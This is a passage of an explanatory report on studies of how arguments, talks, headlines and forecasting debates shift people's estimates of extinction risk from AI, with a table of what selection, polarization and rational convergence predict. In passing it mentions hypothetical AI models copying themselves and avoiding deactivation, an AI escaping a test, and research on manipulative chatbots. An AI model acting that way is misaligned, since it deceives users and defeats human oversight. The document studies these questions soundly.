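| Expert opinion | Experts often give a substantial chance of extinction or similar disempowerment | No expert group has shown skill at forecasting speculative events more than five years ahead | The smallest |

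AI Impacts warns that these ten arguments often rely on the same evidence or lead to the same scenario, so a reader who treated them as independent would count some evidence more than once.

### The AI Impacts poll

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four rounds of polling with about 570 people, 500 of them in the main round. Participants estimated how likely very advanced AI would be to cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment if humanity developed it. Each then read one of the ten arguments in the table or a control argument, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and gave a second estimate. Grace calls the poll "small and scrappy" and did not check the data carefully.

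In the main round, which left out the counterarguments, 20% of participants raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% did not change them. The average estimate rose by about 1.3%, which apparently means percentage points. If about 100 people raised their estimates and 75 lowered them, the difference could be due to chance, since a split at least that uneven would occur about 7% of the time if both directions were equally likely.

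Some participants probably changed their estimates without changing their minds. Participants answered with a text box, a slider or buttons showing ranges such as 5–25%, and those with sliders changed their estimates much more often, in both directions. Someone who set a slider to 24% and later tried to repeat her answer could easily land on 22% or 27%. The buttons also produced lower estimates, perhaps because options like "under 1%" made a low answer seem more acceptable.

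The overall median was 11% and the mean 24%, so many members of the public already gave high estimates. But people may not take these numbers very seriously. One reader of the poll pointed out that the world would look different if a typical person really believed there was a one-in-nine chance of extinction.

### Adding counterarguments

When AI Impacts printed counterarguments below each argument, 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 left them unchanged. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about once in 80 times. Many of those who lowered their estimates also said they found the argument for danger fairly compelling.

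The AI Impacts polling supports persuasive-arguments theory's claim that the mix of arguments determines which way people move. A forum reader may become more worried after seeing an argument for danger alone, but less worried after seeing it with two objections. However, AI Impacts compared separate rounds of polling instead of randomly deciding who saw the counterarguments, so other differences between the rounds may have contributed to the result. Only 40 people saw the counterarguments.

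The counterarguments also came last. A reader of the poll suggested printing a reply under each one to see whether the direction of the change would reverse again. If the argument people read last has a large influence on them, a forum could publish every sceptical objection and still make its readers more worried, as long as worried members usually replied.

### The argument about music

The control argument claimed only that AI might contribute substantially to music production. AI Impacts introduced it, like the others, as an argument that advanced AI might threaten humanity. Participants rated it the third most compelling of the eleven arguments. It also did better at raising estimates than two of the real arguments.

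A control shows how much people's answers change for reasons other than an argument's content. People may forget their first answer, think harder the second time, or assume that the researcher expects a change. If estimates rise by 1 point after an irrelevant argument and by 3 points after a real one, the real argument's content accounts for about 2 of the 3 points.

The poll was too small to make this comparison for any single argument, because only about 45 people read each one. If individual changes had a standard deviation of 10 points, the average change for one argument would have a standard error of about 1.5 points, which is larger than the poll's average rise. The music argument's success means that the poll provides little evidence that people were responding to what the arguments said, but with so few readers per argument, it doesn't prove that real arguments have no effect.

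A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* suggested that participants may have found the control argument compelling as a claim about music. This would explain its high rating, but not why it raised risk estimates more than two arguments about danger did.

Another commenter had a good explanation for why the argument from expert opinion did poorly. Participants read that experts give extinction a chance of, for example, 5%. Someone who had answered 24% would find this reassuring, while someone who had answered 1% might find it alarming, and both would be sensibly deferring to the experts. A fact that worried people often cite as a reason for concern can therefore lower the average estimate of an audience already more worried than the experts.

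### A book talk at Harvard

The study at the Harvard event tested a longer exposure. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on the argument of his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He then answered questions from Greg Kestin, the study's other author, for about 35 minutes and from the audience for another 13. Kestin also raised objections, such as the possibility that AI systems trained on human writing will better understand human goals.

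Of about 180 people who came, 129 completed the first survey and 113 the second, and Kestin and Soares could match 89 people across the two. The mean estimate among those 89 rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. These figures are approximate because people chose from seven ranges and Kestin and Soares used the midpoint of each. This method would count a rise from 59% to 61% as 20 points and a rise from 41% to 59% as no change.

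Attendees who had previously heard less about the arguments raised their estimates more. The average increase was 12 points among those who had heard a little, 10 among those who had heard a moderate amount, and 3 among those who had heard a great deal. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them, but ten people are too few to show that experts react differently. If they were as likely to raise their estimates as the attendees who had heard a great deal (22%), there would be about an 8% chance that none of the ten did.

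Persuasive-arguments theory predicts this pattern, since newcomers have the most arguments left to hear. But newcomers may also have weaker opinions and so respond more to the mood of the group. Their confidence also rose by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the whole sample.

Before the talk, attendees who knew more about the arguments did not give significantly higher estimates. This seems to be only weak evidence against the idea that years of exposure make people more worried, because a sample of 89 would usually miss a weak relationship and the way people chose to attend could have hidden a strong one. Someone who knows little about AI risk will probably go to a talk with such an alarming title only if she is already worried, while a well-read sceptic might go out of professional interest. The less and more knowledgeable attendees could then arrive equally worried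 even if, in the general population, people who know the arguments are much more worried.

The study had no control group, such as people who answered both surveys but heard a talk on something else. Forty people completed only the first survey, and unconvinced listeners may have been more likely to skip the second. If none of those 40 changed their minds, the average rise among everyone who took the first survey would be about 4.4 points instead of 6.4. Soares, who gave the talk and co-wrote the book, also had an interest in the result. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that the audience selected itself and that people may have felt pressure to report more worry after the talk, although the surveys were anonymous.

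### Articles, videos and headlines

An older study by the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns for public awareness of existential risks, tested news articles and videos. Alexia Georgiadis ran ten surveys of 50 people each in the United States and the Netherlands. Participants estimated the likelihood that AI would cause human extinction within a century, read or watched one item, and then estimated it again. The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, and it rose more after videos than after articles.

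Every participant saw an item about AI risk, so this study had no control group either. Georgiadis also counted people as more aware of the danger if they ranked AI higher among possible causes of extinction or mentioned it for the first time. By this measure, the items worked on 40% of participants. But this method counts every upward move as a success and every downward move as no effect, so random changes can only add to the total. If AI Impacts had scored its main round this way, it would have reported that arguments worked on 20% of people, without mentioning the 15% who became less worried.

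*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the largest experiments, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned people to see five headlines with short introductions about existential risk, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. A control group saw no headlines. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in a single newspaper style so that differences in writing would not affect the results.

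The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause such a catastrophe by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, on a scale from 1 to 5, or by 6% to 7% of the scale's range. On a 1–10 scale in the third experiment, the rise was 0.31 points but no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of hypotheses. The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. If all 69 were false, the usual 5% threshold would still produce three or four positive results on average.

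Random assignment makes it very likely that the headlines caused the difference. But a capability rating doesn't measure how likely someone thinks extinction is, because they may become more convinced that AI could cause it while still thinking that it almost certainly won't. Participants still considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones after reading five alarming headlines.

### Demand effects

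Participants often guess what a researcher hopes to find and adjust their answers to fit, which psychologists call a demand effect. Someone who gives a 10% chance of extinction, watches a video about killer AI and is then asked again can easily guess that the researcher expects a higher number. She may answer 15% to be polite or to show that she paid attention.

The way researchers ask about a change can strongly bias the answers. In *Effective AI Outreach*, Wilson gave 100 Americans one of four short readings about AI risk and then asked whether it had affected their concern. 79% said they were more concerned and 2% said less. But Wilson had not measured their concern beforehand, and 20 of the participants were friends and family. Three of the question's five options were for more concern (slightly, moderately or much more) and only one was for less, so a person who clicked at random would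 report more concern 60% of the time.

Wilson's results also conflict with the AI Impacts poll. In Wilson's study, 80% of the people who read about experts' concerns reported more concern and none reported less, whereas expert opinion was the least effective argument in the poll. The two texts were different, but the difference in questions probably explains part of the conflict, because people may say that a text worried them without giving a higher probability.

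A control group helps only if its members have similar reasons to please the researcher. Hoes and Gilardi's control group saw no headlines, so its members had fewer clues about what the experiment was testing. The music argument was a better control in this respect, because the participants who read it got the same introduction about AI threatening humanity as the other participants.

Studies of conversations with AI have developed other safeguards. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), a study of manipulative chatbots, added distractor questions and measured people's beliefs in several ways. *Just the Facts* (2026), on reducing belief in conspiracy theories, had a control group talk to an AI about an unrelated topic, such as whether cats or dogs are better. The control group also keeps researchers from mistaking regression to the mean for persuasion. Unusually high or low answers tend to be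 followed by more ordinary ones, so a person who puts the risk of AI catastrophe at 90% on a bad day may answer 70% the next day without hearing any argument.

### How long the effects last

None of these five studies of AI risk asked participants for their estimates again weeks later. The best indication of how quickly the effects might fade comes from research on politics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults discussed political issues for an average of nine minutes with an AI that tried to persuade them. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained. If the Harvard audience's rise of 6.4 points faded at the same rate, about 2.5 points would remain after a month.

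The closest thing to a follow-up on AI risk is *Draft quantitative analysis of interviews with 97 AI* (Shermohammed and Gates, 2023), which reports on interviews Vael Gates held with AI researchers in early 2022. Gates asked the researchers to respond to two arguments: that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that they will have an incentive to avoid being switched off. Five to six months later, 51% said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work.

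*Predicting research interest in AI alignment* reports that 82 of the 86 people contacted replied to the follow-up, and that newcomers to the subject were perhaps more likely to report a lasting effect. But Gates did not ask for risk estimates, and a "lasting effect" could be a small change or even a firmer belief that the arguments fail. Keating's experiment on political discussions also found that people misremember their earlier opinions. The share of researchers who changed their minds about something during the interview, 24 of 58, is probably too high for the whole group, because Gates tended not to ask people who seemed frustrated or unlikely to have changed their minds.

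These results still suggest that a long conversation can do more than a short text, especially since Field's readings had no clear effect on AI experts. In the British study of political persuasion, conversations with an AI moved people's views 41% to 52% more than a written message from the same AI. In a conversation, the persuader can answer a person's particular objections.

An introductory course should be a stronger test, since it combines weeks of reading with regular discussion. But no course organiser appears to have published students' risk estimates from before and after. *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* reports that BlueDot Impact, one of the largest providers, tracks attendance, ratings of the reading and how well students feel they understand the material. *ML Safety Scholars Summer 2022 Retrospective*, a report on a summer programme with 63 graduates, mentions plans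 for follow-up surveys about the programme's longer-run effects.

These courses did not record estimates, and their students were not typical outsiders. *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard’s first AI safety course* describes selecting students by their interest, background and score on a first assignment. Another course, in 2022, had 342 participants, of whom 18 worked on AI safety when they were accepted and 123 did in early 2024. The organisers estimated that only 20 of the additional 105 were doing such work because of the course. The rest were apparently heading for the field already, so their estimates might have risen during the course anyway.

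### How the shifts compare with the gap

The table compares the five studies that tested texts, videos or talks.

| Study | Participants | Exposure | Result | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | 500 people in the main round | One written argument | Average estimate up about 1.3 points | Argument about music |
| Kestin and Soares | 89 people at a Harvard talk | About an hour | Average estimate up 6.4 points | None |
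| Existential Risk Observatory | 500 Americans and Dutch | One article or video | Average estimate up 6.8 points | None |
| Hoes and Gilardi | 10,800 Americans and Britons | Five headlines | Capability rating up 0.25–0.28 on a 1–5 scale | No headlines |
| Wilson | 100 Americans | One short reading | 79% reported more concern | None |

The leaders surveyed in 2026 had a mean estimate of 34%, about 16 points above the 2024 mean for AI researchers. The rises at Harvard and in the Existential Risk Observatory's surveys were each about two-fifths the size of that gap, and the rise in the AI Impacts poll was about a twelfth. The studies with the larger rises had no control group, so demand effects may partly explain why those rises were larger.

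Percentage points also make the Harvard result look more relevant than it is, because the audience started near 50%. In odds, its average rose from about 1.02:1 to 1.32:1, a factor of 1.3. The same factor would take an AI researcher from 10% to less than 13%. The Existential Risk Observatory's factor of about 1.6 would take her to about 15%, which is still closer to 10% than to the leaders' median of 25%.

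A higher number in a survey may also mean little to the person who gives it. Wilson cites a 2023 survey by the research group Rethink Priorities in which 22% of Americans thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause extinction within 50 years, but 72% worried little or not at all about AI in everyday life. Members of the AI safety community have often changed careers because of their estimates. An article that raises a reader's answer by 7 points has probably not given her the kind of belief that leads people to change careers.

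### One exposure and years of discussion

Someone who has belonged to the community for five years has heard hundreds of arguments. Their combined effect depends on how quickly the effect of each one fades, so we can't estimate it by multiplying the effect of one argument by the number heard. Suppose a conversation raises a person's estimate by 5 points, and 2 remain a month later. If those 2 points are permanent, a conversation every month will add 24 points in a year. If the remaining effect keeps shrinking by 60% a month, the same conversations will never raise her estimate by more than about 8 points. A single follow-up after one month can't distinguish between these two cases.

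Later arguments may also have less effect, as the small shifts among well-read Harvard attendees suggest. But a short experiment leaves out repetition, social comparison and relying on the field for income. These could keep raising estimates after the arguments are no longer new, or keep them from falling.

In ordinary life, people who worry about AI risk look for more to read about it, so comparing heavy readers with light readers would exaggerate the effect of reading. Experiments avoid this problem by assigning what people read.

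Finally, a small average shift can hide large changes in a few people. Suppose 1,000 people read an essay, and 20 of them go from 5% to 50% while the rest don't change their estimates. The average rises by only 0.9 points, less than in the AI Impacts poll. If those 20 people then join the AI safety community and nobody else does, the essay will have persuaded every new member. So arguments could have weak average effects even if nearly everyone in the community was persuaded by them. To find out whether this happens, researchers would have to follow the few people who change their minds a great deal, but the published studies mostly report averages.

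## What happened when concerned and sceptical forecasters debated AI risk

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, superforecasters and experts spent four months forecasting and debating threats to humanity. By the end, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. A second debate in 2023 involved people who disagreed even more, and their views were still very far apart after eight weeks. If arguments explain the AI safety community's high estimates, hearing those arguments at length should also persuade outsiders, but it persuaded very few in these debates.

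### How the tournament worked

The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats, climate change or existential risk in general. It counted a fall in the world's population below 5,000 as extinction. Unlike AI Impacts, it did not count permanent disempowerment, so its figures should be lower.

In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, an economist who helped run the tournament, describes its four stages. Participants first made forecasts in private. They then worked in teams, superforecasters with superforecasters and experts with experts from all the fields. Next, the organisers merged the teams so that superforecasters and experts worked together. Finally, each team looked at other teams' forecasts. Participants could revise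 their estimates at every stage and had to explain them, and they wrote more than five million words.

The organisers set money aside to pay bonuses in 2024 and 2030 for accurate forecasts on questions that would be settled within a few years. They could not reward correct predictions of extinction this way, because nobody would be alive to collect the bonus. For long-range questions they therefore used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what others will say. Participants gave their own estimates, which earned them nothing, and then predicted the estimates of superforecasters and experts. Teammates also voted for the most useful comments and explanations, and the winners received cash prizes.

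### How far the estimates moved

Before any discussion, the median AI expert gave extinction from AI a 6% chance and the median superforecaster gave it 0.5%. During the tournament the gap shrank from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6. In odds terms, the experts' estimate fell from about 13 times the superforecasters' to about 8 times. All of the narrowing came from the experts lowering their estimate, since the superforecasters lowered theirs slightly too.

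Karger gives this change little weight. The test that makes it look statistically significant treats the forecasts as independent, although teammates influenced one another. News about AI safety may also have reassured the experts during the tournament. The experts' final median comes from only 29 people, according to a summary by the Institute and Rose Hadshar.

Attrition might explain some of the narrowing. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* cites dropout rates of 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters. Suppose five experts start at 1%, 3%, 6%, 10% and 20%, a median of 6%. If the two most worried leave, the median falls to 3%, the same fall as in the tournament, even though nobody has changed their mind. Whether this happened in the tournament depends on when people left and how worried they were.

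### A stage of discussion among peers

The second stage resembled enclave deliberation, because superforecasters and experts each talked only among themselves. Comparing people's private forecasts with the ones they gave after this stage is probably the closest thing to an enclave experiment on AI risk. If such discussions move groups further from outsiders, the experts' median should have risen and the superforecasters' should have fallen.

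The opening and closing medians can't isolate this stage's effect, because two rounds of contact with the other side followed it. If the experts' median rose during the second stage, it later fell by the full amount of that rise plus another 3 points. The superforecasters' small fall is in the direction polarization predicts, but it could have happened at any stage. The Institute has released raw forecasts, so researchers can study the stages separately.

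Even a clear result would need careful interpretation. The expert teams mixed AI specialists with people who studied nuclear weapons or the climate, so they were less uniform than an AI safety organisation. The organisers also did not have a comparison group forecast privately throughout the tournament, so they could not separate the effect of talking from the effect of thinking about the questions for longer.

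### Why so few people changed their minds

The organisers had expected debate to bring participants' views closer together. Avital Morris, looking back with the Institute, reports that participants disagreed nearly as much at the end as at the beginning about the questions that had divided them most.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say this would be puzzling if participants were Bayesians who methodically weighed evidence about the distant future. They find it less puzzling if participants mostly looked for evidence that confirmed their existing beliefs, and did so more freely when later events were unlikely to embarrass them. In support, they report that strong believers in AI risk made particularly extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years.

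That pattern also has a more charitable explanation. Suppose two people are forecasting something that now stands at 100. One expects it to grow by 10 every year and the other by 10%. Both predict 110 after one year. They predict 130 and 133 after three years, and 600 and about 11,700 after fifty. They have disagreed all along, but the disagreement is obvious only in the distant forecasts. Karger similarly notes in the interview that a flat line and the start of an exponential curve are hard to tell apart. The superforecasters' low estimates for 2100 were also no more likely to be proved wrong soon than the experts' high ones, so a lack of feedback could have misled either side.

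Participants often blamed the format. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, says in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* that he thought the organisers had spread the debate too thinly over 59 questions, and that he noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. Many superforecasters thought recent progress in AI was the same kind of hype that had led to earlier disappointments, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. His main success was with someone who found it mysterious how an AI could ever understand causes. After McCluskey referred him to the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, this person began to think the problem might be solvable, but he probably had other doubts that they never discussed.

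Another participant complained that only about a third of the people in his group took part in the discussion. Yet another participant said he waited more than a week for replies and had forgotten his own reasoning by the time they came. He also said he felt no connection to a dozen mostly anonymous usernames.

These complaints weaken the tournament as a test of whether the arguments are persuasive, because arguments can't persuade people who never properly hear them. But the Institute found that few of even the most active participants changed their minds. Some of the exchanges Karger read also failed for reasons that more activity wouldn't fix. For example, an expert would cite the estimates in *The Precipice*, a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, and a superforecaster would reply that one philosopher's opinion wasn't evidence.

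### Overestimating other people's worry

Using reciprocal scoring, Karger and colleagues also found that strong believers in AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of it. The believers seem to have thought their view was more widely shared than it was.

Ordinary conversation could produce this mistake. A researcher whose colleagues mostly put the risk at 30% has heard very few people say 0.3%, so her guess about forecasters in general will probably be too high. She may also assume that the arguments that persuaded her must have persuaded anyone else who has studied the question carefully.

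The mistake could keep estimates high through social comparison or sincere deference. An expert who privately puts the risk at 10% and thinks other careful forecasters put it at 8% has little reason to reconsider. If she learned that their median was below 1%, she would have to decide whether she or they had missed something. Participants had this opportunity in the tournament's last stage, when they looked at other teams' forecasts. Some of the fall in the experts' median might have come from such corrections, but most participants apparently decided that the other side had missed something.

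People who predicted others' views well tended to give lower estimates themselves. The median estimate for extinction from AI was 0.24% among the fifth of experts who were best at predicting others' views, compared with 3% among all AI experts. Among the best fifth of superforecasters, it was 0.088%. These results may not show that the people with the best judgment are the least worried. Hadshar points out that superforecasters did better than experts only at predicting other superforecasters, whom many of them already knew. The 0.24% figure also comes from only five experts.

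### A smaller and more intensive debate

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a second debate in April and May 2023, partly to find out whether better engagement would produce more agreement. It recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 concerned experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy and others in effective altruism. Open Philanthropy also paid for the project. The Institute asked about existential catastrophe, defined as extinction or a collapse of civilisation lasting at least a million years.

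The debate was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. For eight weeks, participants read background material, argued online and met on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. By the end, each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding is a poor explanation for any remaining disagreement.

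The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group accounted for nearly all the movement in percentage points, but the two groups' odds changed by similar factors, with the concerned group's falling by a factor of about 1.3 and the sceptics' rising by a factor of 1.2. The concerned group's odds were about 330 times the sceptics' at the start and still about 200 times as high at the end.

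The debate may not have caused even this modest convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because politicians and the public had started giving AI risk more attention after OpenAI released GPT-4. Those three would have seen that news without the debate. The Institute had also chosen participants who disagreed strongly, so regression to the mean could explain some of the change.

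Karger sees no sign that participants would have agreed if they had spent 1,000 hours on the project. The experiment can't rule that out, but people who already understood each other's case would have had few new arguments left to hear.

### Different expectations about how the world changes

The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change someone's mind about AI risk. The Institute hoped to find some that would be settled by 2030. The best shared crux was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar body would conclude that the leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation without human help. The Institute calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow a typical gap of 22.7 percentage points by only 1.2 points.

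The crux is weak partly because the sceptics gave it only about a 1% chance of happening. If it did happen, they would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%, which is a large change in odds but still far below the concerned group's estimate. The concerned group also said that a war between major powers would change its estimate considerably, perhaps because governments at war would invest heavily in AI.

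Most of the disagreement therefore concerned things that nobody will be able to check by 2030. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that AI would outperform people in at least 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. But the sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, which made rapid human extinction seem unlikely. The concerned group started from the observation that less intelligent species often die out when a more intelligent one arrives, as large mammals did on most continents after humans appeared. Its members were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics considered a poor guide to the future.

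The tournament had found a similar divide. In a survey afterwards, superforecasters raised their median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1% when they assumed that AGI would arrive by 2070, and experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. The experts' estimate was still six times as high, so most of the disagreement was about what would follow from AGI. AI experts also gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2% or 3%.

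Such differences may have little to do with AI. Participants in the tournament who gave higher estimates of AI risk also tended to give higher estimates of nuclear and biological risk, so they may think civilisation is fragile in general. If people who think this are more likely to join the AI safety community, selection could explain part of the community's high estimates, even among members who had never thought about AI before joining. But participants may have had good reasons to link the risks, since a government that handles one danger badly will probably handle others badly too.

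The two groups' forecasts were closest when the Institute asked about the next thousand years and widened the question to include an AI-caused halving of the population or very low well-being. The sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. Some sceptics objected to the idea that they weren't worried at all, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". A gap of 20 percentage points in estimates for 2100 can therefore make two people's views of AI look more different than they are, especially if one of them mainly expects the danger to arrive later.

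### Peers as a crux

One of the most informative cruxes for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. The Institute thinks this is most likely because participants would take a trusted colleague's change of mind as a sign of important new information. It accepts that some might simply follow their friends, and has not yet distinguished between the two motives.

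Participants were predicting how they would react, so the finding doesn't show that peers had shaped their existing estimates. But it suggests how a group's opinion could stay fixed for a long time and then change quickly. For example, ten sceptics might each take AI risk much more seriously if at least half of the group did. Evidence that directly convinced only two of them would change no one else's mind, but slightly stronger evidence that convinced five would lead the other five to follow. An outsider who treated these ten changes of mind as independent judgments would be wrong, because the last five were responding to the first five.

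Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten and is widely read in the AI safety community, described how the tournament affected his own estimate of the chance of extinction from AI. He lowered it from 33% to 20–25% after learning that experts and superforecasters gave much lower figures, because he felt he ought to defer to them. But when he read McCluskey's account of the sceptics' arguments, he found them weak and became less willing to defer. He changed his estimate more than most participants in the tournament changed theirs, and other people's estimates influenced him more than their arguments did.

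### Which side has been more accurate so far

By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
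| AI's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did better on all four outcomes, giving each one between 2 and 4 times the probability that the superforecasters did. Multiplying these four likelihood ratios gives about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour, which is too high because it treats the outcomes as independent. Language models improving faster than people expected probably explains most of them, so the fair ratio is much closer to the ratio for one outcome.

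The experts' advantage also disappears when the other subjects are included. The experts expected direct air capture, which removes carbon dioxide from the atmosphere, to collect 0.60 million tonnes a year by 2024, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. In both fields the experts expected faster technological change than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on the climate. Overall, the two groups were about equally accurate, and neither beat a simple rule that assumed current trends would continue.

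People's accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk. So the results give sceptics a reason to doubt their expectations about AI's abilities, but they don't show that people who foresaw rapid progress are better judges of whether it will end in extinction. The next large set of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have declared by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

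### Superforecasters as a community

Superforecasters have a community of their own, so they may not be neutral judges of the dispute. Many have discussed forecasts with one another for years, and Karger recruited some of them through a forum where they decide what to work on next. Three told him they wouldn't enjoy the tournament because they thought the experts were wrong about the risks. If others stayed away for the same reason, the median for all superforecasters could be even lower than 0.38%. Karger adds that the most worried experts may also have stayed away, because they preferred to work on reducing the risks.

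The superforecasters earned their record on questions about elections, prices and protests that were settled within a year or two. Assuming slow change often works well on such questions. Forecasters who built their reputation partly on that assumption may share a habit of giving low estimates, which could be wise or could fail badly when something new arrives. Their agreement, like that of the AI safety community, is weaker evidence than the same number of independent opinions.

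One commenter on the Institute's announcement noted that the forecasting group Samotsvety and the forecasting site Metaculus had both done well in a recent competition and gave higher estimates of AI risk than the typical superforecaster. The commenter warned that the sample was tiny and that social ties might explain the pattern. Metaculus, for example, is popular with people who already worry about existential risk.

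The groups also seem to have reacted differently to the same events. Astral Codex Ten reports that Metaculus's estimate of an AI catastrophe rose from 6% in the summer of 2022 to 15% a year later, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. When the Institute asked a few of the tournament's forecasters again in May 2023, most had not changed their minds. But Metaculus is open to anyone, so worried newcomers could have raised its figure even if no existing forecaster became more worried.

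### What the lack of convergence implies

Selection explains the results most easily, since it predicts that people will arrive with different views and keep them. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, so many already had links to the wider community from which AI safety recruits. But the experts might have acquired their views at those meetups, through good arguments or social pressure. Estimates that barely changed in 2022 are therefore weak evidence of how people first reached them.

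The results are hard to explain with persuasive-arguments theory. When Vinokur and Burnstein mixed students from opposite sides of an issue, the two sides moved much closer together in a single discussion. The tournament's mixed teams moved less. The theory can explain this if both sides already knew the main arguments, which was probably true of many experts but, on McCluskey's account, not of many superforecasters. Self-categorization theory explains the results better, because merging two teams with strong identities may have reminded everyone which side they were on. One participant suspected that this had made people stubborn. If so, belonging to the AI safety community could keep members' estimates of AI risk high even when they regularly talk to sceptics.

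The debate's results are hardest to reconcile with the rational convergence explanation, at least in its simplest form. If the evidence clearly supported a high estimate, skilled forecasters who spent 80 hours on it and could restate the case accurately should have moved more than 0.02 percentage points. They may have misjudged the evidence, as they misjudged the pace of AI progress, but the concerned experts could have misjudged it too.

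A weaker version could still be true, in which both sides reason well from very different starting points, like Ann and Ben in the earlier example. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10 would raise the concerned group's estimate in the 2023 debate from 25% to 77%, but the sceptics' only from 0.1% to 1%. In that case, evidence alone can't explain why members of the AI safety community have higher estimates than sceptics who have studied the same arguments. The explanation must also include why the two groups started so far apart.

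## Which observable patterns would tell the explanations apart

Selection, group polarization and rational convergence all predict that members of the AI safety community will be more worried than outsiders. Their predictions differ on how each person's estimate of the risk changes before joining, during membership and after leaving. With records of these estimates, and similar records for outsiders, researchers could work out roughly how much each process contributes.

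### What each explanation predicts

The table shows what each explanation predicts if it operates alone. "All three" marks the patterns that every explanation predicts, so observing them gives no reason to prefer one over the others.

| Pattern | Selection | Group polarization | Rational convergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members worry more than outsiders (all three) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Friends have similar estimates (all three) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
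| People who know the arguments best worry most (all three) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Spread of estimates over time (all three) | Can narrow as people with low estimates leave | Can narrow within each circle of people who talk | Can narrow as people pool what they know |
| Newcomers' estimates on arrival | Already about as high as veterans' | Higher than outsiders' but lower than veterans' | Close to those of outsiders with the same starting odds and evidence |
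| Change with years of membership | None | A rise, fastest at the beginning | A rise or fall when important evidence appears |
| Leavers' estimates | Lower than stayers' before they leave, and steady afterwards | May drift back down after they stop talking to members | Steady until they learn something new |
| New arguments against peers' positions | Neither changes estimates | Both do, and friends' positions may do so without reasons | Good arguments do, and positions do if peers know more |
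| Response to good news | None | A smaller fall than among comparable outsiders | The same fall as among comparable outsiders |
| Outsiders who see the same evidence | No move towards members' estimates | Little movement unless they join the discussion | The same change in odds as members |
| Private against public estimates | The same | Public estimates may be higher | The same |

A rise in members' risk estimates during their first years is consistent with both group polarization and rational convergence, because newcomers have the most conversations and the most evidence ahead of them. People who leave are more informative because they stop having the conversations but keep what they learned. Suppose a member who puts the risk at 35% leaves to look after a parent and stops discussing AI. If her colleagues' approval or her own repetition kept the estimate high, it should drift down over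 the next year or two. If evidence persuaded her, it should stay near 35% until she learns something new. The test is imperfect because she would still remember any one-sided arguments she heard, which could keep her estimate high even if group polarization had raised it.

Good news is also more informative than bad news, because the evidence and the community's leaning then push estimates in opposite directions. When an AI system escapes from a test, both push estimates up. Suppose members and a matched set of outsiders all put the chance of catastrophe at 30%, and an AI passes a demanding safety test that it would be half as likely to pass if catastrophe were coming. Everyone's estimate should fall to about 18%. If the outsiders' estimates do but the members' fall only to 26%, the members may be protecting their view, or they may know of a flaw in the test. Researchers would need to ask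 for their reasons and have someone outside the dispute check them.

### Splitting a rise into exit, within-person change and entry

Suppose a group of 100 people has an average estimate of 20%. Twenty people who averaged 10% leave, so the remaining 80 average 22.5%. Those 80 then revise their estimates, and their average rises to 25.5%. Then 40 people join with an average of 36%, which brings the average for the 120 people to 29%. Of the 9-point rise, exit accounts for 2.5 points, within-person change for 3 points and entry for 3.5 points.

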